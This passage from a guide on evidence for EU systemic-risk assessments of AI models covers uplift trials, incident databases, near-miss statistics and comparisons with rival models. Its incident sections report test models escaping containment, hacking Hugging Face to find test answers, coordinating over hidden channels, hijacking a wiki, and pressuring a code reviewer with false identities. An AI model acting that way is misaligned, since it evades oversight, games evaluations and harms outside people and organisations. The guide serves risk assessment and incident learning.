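Some findings are not made public for security reasons. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) shares its findings directly with leading AI companies, British officials and allied governments. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) reports that some developers release only partial details of biological tools, partly to limit misuse. Finding little public literature on a dangerous capability is therefore not good evidence that the capability is missing. A provider can ask such institutes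 what they are able to share, and should say in its Model Report where it expects the public evidence to be incomplete.

The most persistent difficulty is that by the time researchers have designed, run and written up a careful study, developers have usually replaced the models it tested.

### Trials of whether AI helps novices in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far of whether LLMs help novices do laboratory work relevant to biological risk. In the summer of 2025, the researchers randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, the participants worked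 without human guidance on five tasks that together modelled the process of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence.

Only 5.2% of participants with AI and 6.6% of those without it completed the three core tasks. After the trial, the researchers pooled the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range ran from 0.74, a slight hindrance, to 2.62, more than a doubling. Participants with AI did tend to get further through the steps of each task.

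The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, but completion rates were low. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so the lack of a significant difference does not show that there was no difference.

The trial was fairly well protected against bias. The researchers preregistered it, and the people who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in. However, one of the trial's two funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that also had a seat on the advisory board.

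Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) got a very different result when they tested models of the same generation on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% range 2.63 to 6.87). The study was smaller, with groups of 10 and 47 people, and only part of it used random assignment. The models alone often did better than the novices using them.

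The two results are compatible, since answering questions about biology and keeping cells alive are different tasks. But they show how much a review's inclusion rules matter, because a review limited to computer-based studies would have reported a large effect, while one limited to laboratory work would have reported a small and uncertain one.

### What a trial of an older model says about a newer one

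The upper limit of 2.62 applies to people who used mid-2025 models after four hours of training in how to use them, so a provider releasing a model in December 2026 cannot treat it as the most its own model could help. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

The internet-only group's results remain useful for longer because they show how well novices do without AI. In a commentary published by the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), one of the trial's researchers considers this baseline one of the trial's main contributions, since experts had previously disagreed about it. However, as with p₀ in the cyber case, the comparison now has to include rival models, which have improved since 2025.

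It also helps to know why participants failed. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks for one of the tasks. According to the original coding, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had chosen correctly. Only 12 went on to succeed, which suggested that manual skill was the obstacle. But the notebooks showed that only 29 of them had used a combination of materials and method that could have worked. If the 12 successes came from those 29, the success rate at the practical stage was as high as 41%.

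Part of the barrier was therefore bad advice, which better models can remove. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly written questions better. This is a good reason to expect a larger effect from a newer model, but measuring how much larger would take another trial.

Benchmarks can provide some evidence between trials. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative, and that recent progress has been concentrated in difficult tasks that may matter more for real-world risk. A provider comparing its model with 2025 models should therefore look at the difficult tasks separately, because an overall score could hide most of the improvement.

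The METR commentary proposes running laboratory trials about twice a year to check what the benchmarks suggest. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, which companies could share, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. The proposal depends on a company being able to tighten its safeguards if a later trial turns out badly, so it does not work for a model whose weights anyone can download, since the developer cannot take them back.

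For now, a provider could most fairly say that mid-2025 models gave novices little or modest help with complete laboratory procedures, and that newer models probably help more, by an unknown amount. The risk estimate should reflect this uncertainty. Although the trial is old, it should still be included because it is the best evidence on how novices perform, but its headline result would be misleading without a date.

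### The International AI Safety Report as a shared review

Providers can start a review from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in which Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) and more than 100 other experts brought together the scientific evidence on the capabilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI. The countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Bletchley commissioned the series of reports. Twenty-nine nations, the EU, the UN and the OECD each nominated a member of the report's advisory panel, but the authors had full discretion over the content. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the report, also chaired one of the working groups behind the Code. The report has 220 pages and 1,451 references, according to a summary by the think tank BISI, also titled *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

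There is a strong case for relying on it, up to a point. No provider chose its authors or its evidence, so a company can use it to check its own reading of the literature. Signatories also recognise the benefits of collaborative efficiency in recital (e) of the Code, and it would be wasteful for fifteen companies to review the same papers separately.

Citing the report would still not usually meet the duty. The search has to suit each systemic risk, whereas a general report has limited space for each one and goes out of date. The report appeared on 3 February 2026, so a provider that relied on it alone that December would have missed Hong and colleagues' paper, dated 18 February, and the November reanalysis of their trial.

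Measure 2.1 requires signatories, when identifying risks, to take into account information from the AI Office, its scientific panel and other initiatives that the AI Office has endorsed for this purpose. Samwald and colleagues list this information separately from model-independent information. So even if the AI Office endorsed the report, the provider would have to read it in addition to doing its own search.

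A more defensible approach is to use the report as a starting point, search for newer work on each risk, and read the original studies behind any finding that could change the release decision. The report and a short update may well be enough for a risk that the new model barely affects. The provider would need to do a full review for cyber offence, where its own tests show a clear jump in ability.

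## Incident databases and reports of near misses

Incident records show what has gone wrong with AI outside the conditions that researchers choose for laboratory trials and benchmarks, sometimes in ways that nobody had thought to test. Providers can search several public collections of these records, but their totals are not comparable because the collections differ in who finds the incidents and what counts as one.

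### The main collections

The AI Incident Database (AIID) records cases in which deployed AI systems caused harm or nearly did. Anyone can submit a report, and editors group reports about the same event under one incident number. Most of the reports are journalism. Atherton (2026) reported that the editors added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, which brought the numbering to 1,618.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor finds its entries automatically. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service called Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day and clusters those that describe the same event. An event counts as an incident if an AI system led to harm, and as a hazard if it plausibly could have. AI also writes a summary of each event and the reasons for its label. Tags record the industry, the people affected,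 the type of harm and the system's task. In early December 2026, the OECD listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards, roughly twelve times the AIID's total. Part of the difference comes from the monitor's breadth. For example, one of its newest entries concerned a Dutch data company's lawsuit against OpenAI over the use of its product database in training, which has little to do with systemic risk.

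AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) takes submissions from the public and filters them before publication (Wei and Heim, 2025, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*). Its scope is wider than the AIID's because it includes controversies, which need not involve any harm. Entries record details such as the developer, sector and issue.

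The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify incidents from the AI Incident Database (AIID) by type of risk, cause and severity. It does not collect incidents itself, so it misses the same ones as the AIID. An AIID page on automated classification gives two reasons for this approach: a language model can keep up if the number of reports grows quickly, and it can reclassify old incidents when researchers change their categories. Both benefits depend on the model classifying incidents well enough.

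### Duplicate entries and inconsistent labels

Automatic clustering can split one event into several entries. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing got out of an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The OECD monitor has at least four entries on this event:

- OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), dated 21 July, names the model GPT-5.6 Sol and lists economic and reputational harm.
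- OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026), dated 28 July, adds harm to human or fundamental rights and identifies the system as ChatGPT.
- OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026), dated 19 August, concerns OpenAI's pause in development after the intrusion.
- OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026), dated 23 August, merges the intrusion with events involving models from Meta and Anthropic.

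A provider that counted entries would record one intrusion as four incidents and miss the events at the other two companies. The descriptions are unreliable too. The 28 July entry describes the models as breaching "four other platforms", but OpenAI (2026) described access to four individual accounts on four services, two of which the models only read.

Missing or wrong model names make it hard to tell which incidents are relevant to a new model. ChatGPT runs on many models, so the product name alone does not identify the one involved. The 19 August entry mentions OpenAI's Astra model, and a hasty reader might attribute the intrusion to it. However, OpenAI had said that no model planned for upcoming release was involved in exploiting Hugging Face. The main model involved was an internal research model, which outsiders could not have learned from the first news reports.

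Human editors can avoid many of these mistakes, but they introduce other patterns into the data. Atherton notes that the time between an event and its entry in the AIID varies considerably, and that the editors sometimes work through older material in batches. The summer 2026 additions included a concentrated set of reports from Kosovo, so a chart of incidents by country would show a sudden rise there that may reflect only the editors' work.

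People who classify incidents also disagree, and a simple percentage can hide how much. Suppose two coders read 100 reports and each labels 10 of them "serious", but they choose the same report only 3 times. They agree on those 3 and on 83 that neither considers serious, so their agreement is 86%. Coders who each picked 10 reports at random would agree 82% of the time by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

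κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.22.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so these coders barely agree on which incidents are serious. A provider should have two people recode a sample of incidents before relying on the severity labels.

### What incident records can show

A single well-documented incident can prove that a harm is possible. If a provider's risk model assumes that AI agents never attack outside systems unless told to, the Hugging Face intrusion shows that this assumption is false, even if such events are rare.

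Incidents can also reveal paths to harm that a provider had not considered. The calculation in the cyber case counted attacks by people who use the new model as a tool, but left out attacks that the provider's own agents might start by accident during testing, before any customer has access. The provider should now add that path to its risk model and estimate it separately, since it does not depend on the number of criminals.

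Incident reports also provide realistic detail for scenarios and tests. A report may show which warning people overlooked or which routine precaution stopped the damage, so that testers can recreate the same conditions in a practice network. A few detailed accounts are more useful for this than many one-line summaries.

### Why the number of reports does not give a rate

A rate needs a denominator, such as the number of models in use, users or attempted attacks. Incident databases contain only the numerator, and an incomplete one. Suppose a provider finds 20 reports of AI-assisted intrusions into European hospitals in a year. If q is the share of intrusions that become public, the true number is roughly

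reported intrusions / q.

There were 400 successful intrusions if 5% become public, and 40 if half do. In the running case, attackers without the new model succeed 10% of the time, so these figures would imply about 4,000 and 400 attempts respectively. With the invented success rates used earlier, releasing the model would then add either 400 or 40 successful attacks a year, and the provider cannot tell which from the database alone.

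Researchers can estimate q in fields with good records. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in the United States reach the aviation regulator's reporting systems. At that rate, 20 reports would mean about 22 events. The AI collections offer no comparable figure. Applying capture-recapture to two of them would probably overstate their coverage, because both rely heavily on the press and contain the same widely covered stories.

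News coverage favours some harms over others. A deepfake of a politician makes a good story, but a hospital that quietly pays a ransom may never appear in the news. Victims also cannot report that AI played a part if they do not know that it did. The incidents missing from the databases are therefore not a random sample, and multiplying every category by the same factor would not correct the totals.

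Trends are difficult to read for similar reasons. Booth (2026), writing in TIME, reported that AIID reports of AI-related incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. If, hypothetically, AI use doubled each year, reported incidents per use would have fallen by a quarter annually. The OECD found that incidents have declined as a share of all AI news, but the amount of AI news is also a poor measure of how much people use AI. The OECD monitor's method also changed in November 2024, according to the OECD's *Event Registry data*, so a trend line that crosses this date may partly reflect the change. Statistical signal detection, which drug regulators use on reports of side effects, can flag unusual patterns without a denominator, but it does not produce rates.

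### What an absence of catastrophes shows

A record without catastrophes puts an upper limit on the likely rate of catastrophe but does not prove safety. Suppose that capable models have been on the market for a combined 300 model-months, such as 25 models for a year each, and none has caused a catastrophe. If the chance of a catastrophe were 1% in each model-month, the chance of seeing none would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. The record therefore rules out rates much above 1% per model-month at 95% confidence, but not lower ones. This is an example of the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper limit at about 3/n after n trials without an event.

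That limit is not very reassuring. If 25 models stay on the market, a rate of 1% per model per month would mean about three catastrophes a year.

The calculation also assumes that all 300 months are equally informative, but months with weaker models may provide almost no evidence about the harm a stronger one could cause. If only 60 of the months involved models as capable as the new one, counting only those raises the limit to 3/60, or 5% a month. This is the basic weakness of past incidents as evidence about unprecedented harms, and a larger database would not remove it.

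### Near misses as a partial answer

Disasters are rare, but incident data that includes near misses is still worth considering because the failures that lead to disasters may be common enough to study. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which less than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm, and 82% caused none. They also cite an estimate that near misses in health care are up to 300 times as common as harmful events.

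A provider can estimate the rate of catastrophes by multiplying the rate of near misses by the chance that a near miss turns into a catastrophe. Suppose there were 6 near misses in 300 model-months, or 2% a month, and analysts judge that one in 50 would have ended in catastrophe without luck or an alert employee. The estimated rate is 0.04% a month, 25 times lower than the limit from the rule of three. If only one near miss in ten becomes known, the estimate rises to 0.4% a month.

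The one-in-50 figure is the weak point because it is a judgment and could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Minor failures may also have different causes from disasters, in which case analysts would learn little about the worst outcomes from counting them. Ratios from hospitals may not apply to AI at all. Near misses are most useful when the path from the observed failure to a catastrophe is short and analysts can identify what prevented the catastrophe.

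Public incident databases contain few near misses because these rarely make the news. Companies usually know the most about their own near misses but have little reason to publish them.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

The intrusion took place while OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with some safeguards turned off. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models escaped their isolated environment, cooperated through channels they were not supposed to have, and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for the test's answers. Other providers learned about it in stages. Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing whose models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Later in July it released a 23-page report, which Fortune (2026) covered. Foo (2026) reported a related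 disclosure by Anthropic for Reuters.

| Date (2026) | What became public | What another provider could have done |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | An autonomous AI agent had attacked Hugging Face (The Record) | Plan for attacks that no person directs |
| 21 July | The agents were OpenAI's own, in an internal test with reduced safeguards (OpenAI) | Check how well its own test environments were isolated |
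| 28 July | The models had got online through a flaw in a named piece of software (OpenAI) | Look for the same software and restrict it |
| 30 July | Anthropic's models had hacked into three companies during cyber tests (Foo) | Search its own past test records for similar events |
| 26 August | OpenAI published a full technical report, and METR and Redwood Research an independent investigation (OpenAI) | Change its test design, monitoring and rules for raising the alarm |

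The August account was much more useful for prevention than the first announcement. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. Impossible tasks seem to have pushed the agents towards extreme measures. OpenAI also found that the monitoring system it now uses to read models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but it was not running on these tests. The public product's instructions and controls could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold, so the incident is stronger evidence about the dangers of testing than about ChatGPT as customers use it.

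In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission. This early evidence stayed inside the company, which told the public about eight weeks later. The people responsible for the response in early July did not know how significant it was. A provider searching every public database in June would have found nothing about these events, although they were already happening. Forlini (2026) reported in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* that on 24 July Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology urged OpenAI to release far more detail so that others could learn from it.

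Anthropic's follow-up shows how an incident at one organisation can prompt a useful search at another. Anthropic screened its transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. The review found the four incidents Anthropic already knew of and no others of similar or worse severity. All four occurred in tests by the same outside partner, which had mistakenly connected the models to the open internet. Other customers of that partner would have wanted to know about the mistake quickly.

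### The UK AI Security Institute's cyber test

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a similar problem that arose a few days after OpenAI's first announcement. AISI was comparing seven models on practice networks, with internet access on and the developers' cyber safeguards off. Between 25 and 28 July, some agents went beyond the test and acted against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the person reviewing it. The reviewer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. Its security team noticed unusual network traffic on 28 July and shut the test down within about an hour.

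Unlike most incident records, AISI's report includes a denominator. The institute ran the challenge 122 times and found unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. These were nine of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 (about 21%) and one of the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Even so, a provider could not use 21% as the chance that a similar model will misbehave. Some tasks contained mistakes that led the agent to believe it had no legitimate way to succeed. The runs also influenced one another, because later agents found and used material that an earlier one had left online. AISI says it cannot tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings. The figure mainly shows that the behaviour was not extremely rare under those conditions.

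AISI had considered open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models, and later concluded that it had been too slow to revisit this judgment. The information made public on 21 July might have prompted it to reconsider, since OpenAI had already described models going to extreme lengths to pass a test. But AISI's agents did not need to escape, so a reader looking only for individual flaws could have missed the connection. A provider reading such reports should look beyond the particular technical flaw and ask which of its own assumptions have failed elsewhere.

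The test was a near miss in the ordinary sense. AISI found that in several cases the outcome had depended on an alert person, and that no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable agent. This gives the provider in the cyber case a reason to raise its estimate of how often such attempts could succeed. AISI has also scanned about 40,000 past test transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

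### Serious-incident reports under Commitment 9

The AI Office may hold better evidence than the public databases. Under Commitment 9 of the Code, a signatory that learns of its model's involvement in a serious incident must send the Office an initial report within two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for serious cybersecurity breaches, and up to 15 days for other harms. The provider then sends updates and a final report covering the chain of events, the root cause and the corrective measures. The Commission issued a form for this in November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, 2025). Filing it is not an admission of wrongdoing (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*).

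Near misses mostly fall outside this duty because the Act defines a serious incident as an event that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of the listed harms, a definition the European Commission (2025) quotes in draft guidance on high-risk systems. The Code calls for data on near misses only where they appear connected to a serious incident.

A case that came to light in September 2026 exposed this gap. OpenAI agents had taken over a dormant German wiki and exchanged messages there in roughly 18,000 posts over two months. Nothing was stolen, and The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that misbehaviour without concrete harm has no obvious reporting deadline. Outside researchers discovered the takeover, so even a strict duty on providers would have depended on OpenAI noticing it. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*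 (2026) reported that OpenAI had not notified the AI Office of the takeover, but a Commission spokesperson had confirmed receiving a report, according to both The Next Web and The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). The spokesperson's statement is probably the better evidence. The Commission also confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a separate incident involving RubyGems, an online software registry.

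Lawyers disagree about whether incidents during testing must be reported. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the intrusion probably falls outside the reporting duty because Article 2(8) of the Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider it reportable, but warn that future incidents may not be. The exemption fits the unreleased research model better than it fits GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved. OpenAI reported the intrusion to the AI Office in any case.

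Other providers do not normally see these reports. Commitment 9 does not provide for the AI Office to pass them on, and Article 55(3) of the Act makes the information subject to confidentiality rules. In July, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them before the incidents became public, according to a Reuters story carried by Euronext. Competitors had to wait for the companies' own announcements. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, conclude that the case shows a need for better information-sharing requirements.

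This makes part of the Code hard to carry out. A provider may have to update its Model Report after a near miss involving another company's similar model, but it has no official way to hear of the near miss. The AI Office could help by circulating anonymised summaries. It has taken a small step in this direction by briefing an advisory body, though engineers would need warnings they can act on. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Office presented an overview of technological developments, including incidents, at a meeting of the Act's Advisory Forum on 16 November.

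### Wei and Heim's proposals for better reporting

Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and health care, to see which arrangements might suit general-purpose AI. They distinguish seven design choices: the system's goal, who sends and receives reports, which types of incident it covers, whether it includes near misses and hazards, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters stay anonymous, and what happens after a report is made. Their conclusions are considerations for designers and do not amount to a complete design.

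The most important choice in designing a reporting system is whether to prioritise learning from incidents or holding companies to account. Few systems do both well, because people who fear a fine will not report their own mistakes. Wei and Heim therefore suggest that governments may need separate systems. Compulsory reporting suits severe harms, with clear thresholds and an early notice that the company can complete later. For near misses, they favour non-punitive reporting open to employees, users and outside experts. They also recommend common formats so that systems can exchange information.

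Vague reporting thresholds make it easier for companies to avoid reporting incidents. In one cited study, American states had exempted breaches of encrypted data from notification. Companies then failed to report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. The wiki takeover raises a similar problem for the Code, because a company can plausibly argue that an alarming event without measurable damage does not meet the reporting threshold.

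Aviation is the usual model for voluntary reporting. Pilots and other staff send reports to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes identifying details, and the aviation regulator generally cannot use the reports for enforcement. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. But when American railways set up a similar scheme, also run by NASA, only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that aviation's success would carry over easily to AI, where companies compete fiercely and share little about their models.

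Their work is a limited guide for Europe because it draws on American cases, does not weigh the costs of reporting against the benefits, and sets aside security incidents in which outsiders compromise an AI system. Still, the AI Office faces the same conflict between learning and accountability, since it receives serious-incident reports and, since August 2026, can also impose fines. A company that has had a harmless near miss has little to gain by reporting it to the office. A separate body without enforcement powers could collect such reports and share the lessons with other providers, but the railway scheme suggests that many companies might not take part unless they had a reason to.

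## Evidence from other providers' models and the market

A provider can test rivals' models on the market, read their documentation and look up other people's results, though rivals rarely publish their near misses. In a risk assessment, comparing models helps a provider predict how its own model will behave and judge how much danger a release would add to what already exists.

### Prediction and marginal risk

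Suppose a rival's model has been on sale for four months and does about as well as the new model on hacking tests. Police have linked the rival's model to many frauds but few network intrusions. The provider in the cyber case might expect similar misuse of its own model, assuming the two models are alike in whatever produced this pattern.

The Code's definition of a "similar model" covers capabilities, propensities (what a model tends to do) and affordances (such as the tools and access it has). Most published comparisons cover only capabilities. In AISI's July test, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in about 21% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in about 3%. A provider that matched its model to one of these on capability scores alone could badly misjudge how its own model would behave.

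Similar models also affect how a provider tests its own model. Under Appendix 3.2 of the Code, testers have to take into account the software that companies already build around similar models, if the provider knows of it and cannot rule out a similar use of its own model. For example, if security firms run a rival's similar model inside an automated intrusion tool, testers should give the new model an equivalent tool.

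Marginal risk is the difference between the risk with a release and the risk without it, which in the cyber case is N × (p₁ − p₀). A provider that counts a rival's model towards p₀ assumes that people who would misuse the new model could and would use the existing one instead. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) divides this assumption into three conditions: attackers know about the rival's model, they can switch to it easily, and they gain nothing from using both models together. The paper considers the first two questionable and the third unlikely to hold, since models with different strengths may be more dangerous together.

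The best comparison for prediction is the model most like the provider's own, while the best comparison for marginal risk is the most useful tool that attackers can get, however different it is from the provider's model.

### Sources of information about other models

Developers usually publish a system card describing a new model's tests and safeguards, but they choose what goes into it. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compared a Chinese developer's statements with independent tests. Z.ai had claimed that its open-weight model's coding ability fell between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. On an unpublished programming benchmark, CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. Z.ai had reported no results for hacking ability or safeguards, so a provider relying on the developer's own figures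 would have learned nothing about p₀.

Scores from different testers are also hard to compare. CAISI's results on one popular programming test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because they use different instructions, supporting software and computing budgets. Where it can, a provider should compare models using results from a single tester.

Independent indices combine many benchmarks into one score. CAISI uses item response theory, a statistical method that jointly estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model, so models can be placed on the same scale even if they did not all take the same tests. On CAISI's scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. This lead corresponds to a success rate of about 91% on a task the weaker model solves half the time, but only about 9% on a task the weaker model solves 1% of the time. The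 same lead can therefore mean a large or small difference between p₁ and p₀, depending on how hard the attack is.

Open-weight models allow the most direct comparison, because a provider can download one, remove its safeguards as an attacker would, and run it on the same practice networks as its own model.

Price also matters because it determines how many attempts an attacker can afford. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 71 attempts with the DeepSeek model for the price of one with Opus. If each had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 97%. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that gets stuck at one step will probably get stuck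 there again. Even so, a test that allows each model the same number of attempts can understate the danger of a cheap one. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page by a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 per attack.

Usage data, such as download counts and traffic through commercial services, can show which models attackers are likely to know about. They are a poor measure of how often people misuse an open-weight model, because anyone can run a copy privately.

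### Information sharing between companies

Companies could fill some of these gaps by exchanging information directly. Signatories recognise in recital (e) of the Code that cooperation may involve agreements to share information about systemic risk that protect sensitive material and comply with EU law. The main industry body for this is the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. OpenAI and Anthropic also collaborated on evaluations in 2025.

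Confidentiality and competition law limit what providers can share with each other. A detailed account of a safeguard may help people get around it, and developers have commercial reasons to keep quiet about unreleased models. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and coordinated practices that restrict competition, which can include exchanging commercially sensitive information. Warning other providers about a flaw in a widely used testing tool is unlikely to cause legal difficulty. Discussing release dates or prices is much riskier, and companies would at least need legal advice before agreeing on which safeguards each will pay for. They therefore have good reason to limit exchanges to technical findings, although a rival's release plans would also help a provider estimate p₀.

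### Epoch AI's review of Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it described a leap in the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. Some people thought the company was exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the claim in June using the public evidence, much as a competing provider would have to.

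The reviewers collected about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks from system cards, public leaderboards and AISI's published charts. Most measured exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. The reviewers combined the scores into an index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a range of 1 to 5 months.

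The review also explained why other observers had seen little difference between the two models. Some had used results from an early version of Mythos Preview, which performed similarly to GPT-5.5, while the version that Anthropic gave to partner organisations in April was much stronger. Several benchmarks were also so easy that both models scored near the maximum. A provider comparing models this way should record the exact version behind each result and give little weight to tests on which both score near the maximum.

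Epoch AI could not settle how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws. No suitable benchmark existed, so it looked at official vulnerability records from 21 notable organisations. The number of serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits to organisations using the model to secure their software, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a heavily checked software library that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in finding flaws probably came more from raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious.

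AISI, which could test the model directly, also reported significant gains in simulated multi-step attacks in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. A provider estimating p₀ therefore has fairly strong evidence that the model is better at developing exploits, though the effect on complete attacks also depends on how well it finds flaws. Giving old and new models the same budget to search the same code would show more about that ability than counting reported flaws.

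### How far open-weight models trail

The gap between open and closed models matters for marginal risk because attackers can run open-weight models without a developer's monitoring. Analysts usually measure the gap by finding when a closed model first reached an open model's score. AISI and CAISI used their own tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's cyber index. Epoch AI also measures the gap in general ability. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) used a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

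| Source | Date (2026) | What the tests covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| CAISI | July | General ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI | July | Short hacking tasks | About 4 months |
| AISI | July | Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |
| Barry | October | Hacking | 6–7 months |
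| Raschka | December | General ability | About 3 months |

Part of the variation comes from the tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of roughly 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can tune their models to public tests or accidentally include the answers in training data. The lag also depends on the date of measurement. In Raschka's analysis, the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, because no better open model had appeared. None of these figures includes unreleased models.

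A lag in months also does not translate directly into p₀. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested an earlier Kimi model on a simulated company network. The Kimi model completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and the best closed model did so in seven of ten. If those rates applied to real attacks, a new closed model as good as the best one would add 60 successful attacks per 100 attempts for people who would otherwise use Kimi K3. But one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 44%, and the simulated network had no active defenders. The comparison shows that a few months' lag can mean a large difference in success rates, but the provider would need many more runs to estimate p₀.

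The lag does suggest how long a closed model's added risk might last. If a new closed model adds ten successful attacks a year and an equally capable open-weight model appears after six months, the closed release adds about five attacks before p₀ catches up. This assumes that the release doesn't affect when the open model appears, but it may, because developers can train models on a competitor's outputs (distillation). If the release makes the open model appear sooner, it adds more risk than this calculation suggests.

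### Safe reference models under Appendix 2

Appendix 2 of the Code sets the conditions for treating a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than an older "safe reference model", a status that reduces the provider's duties. The comparison applies to one systemic risk at a time, so a model might meet the conditions for the risk of harmful manipulation but not for the risk of cyber offence.

A safe reference model must meet three conditions:

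1. It was on the market before the publication of the Safety and Security chapter, or it has been through the full assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has its Model Report.
2. The signatory has sufficient visibility into its characteristics, such as its architecture, capabilities and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the signatory's own models, and for others if the signatory has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the model's parameters.
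3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model then has to meet three conditions of its own:

1. After identifying the risks, the signatory does not foresee any materially different way in which the harm could occur.
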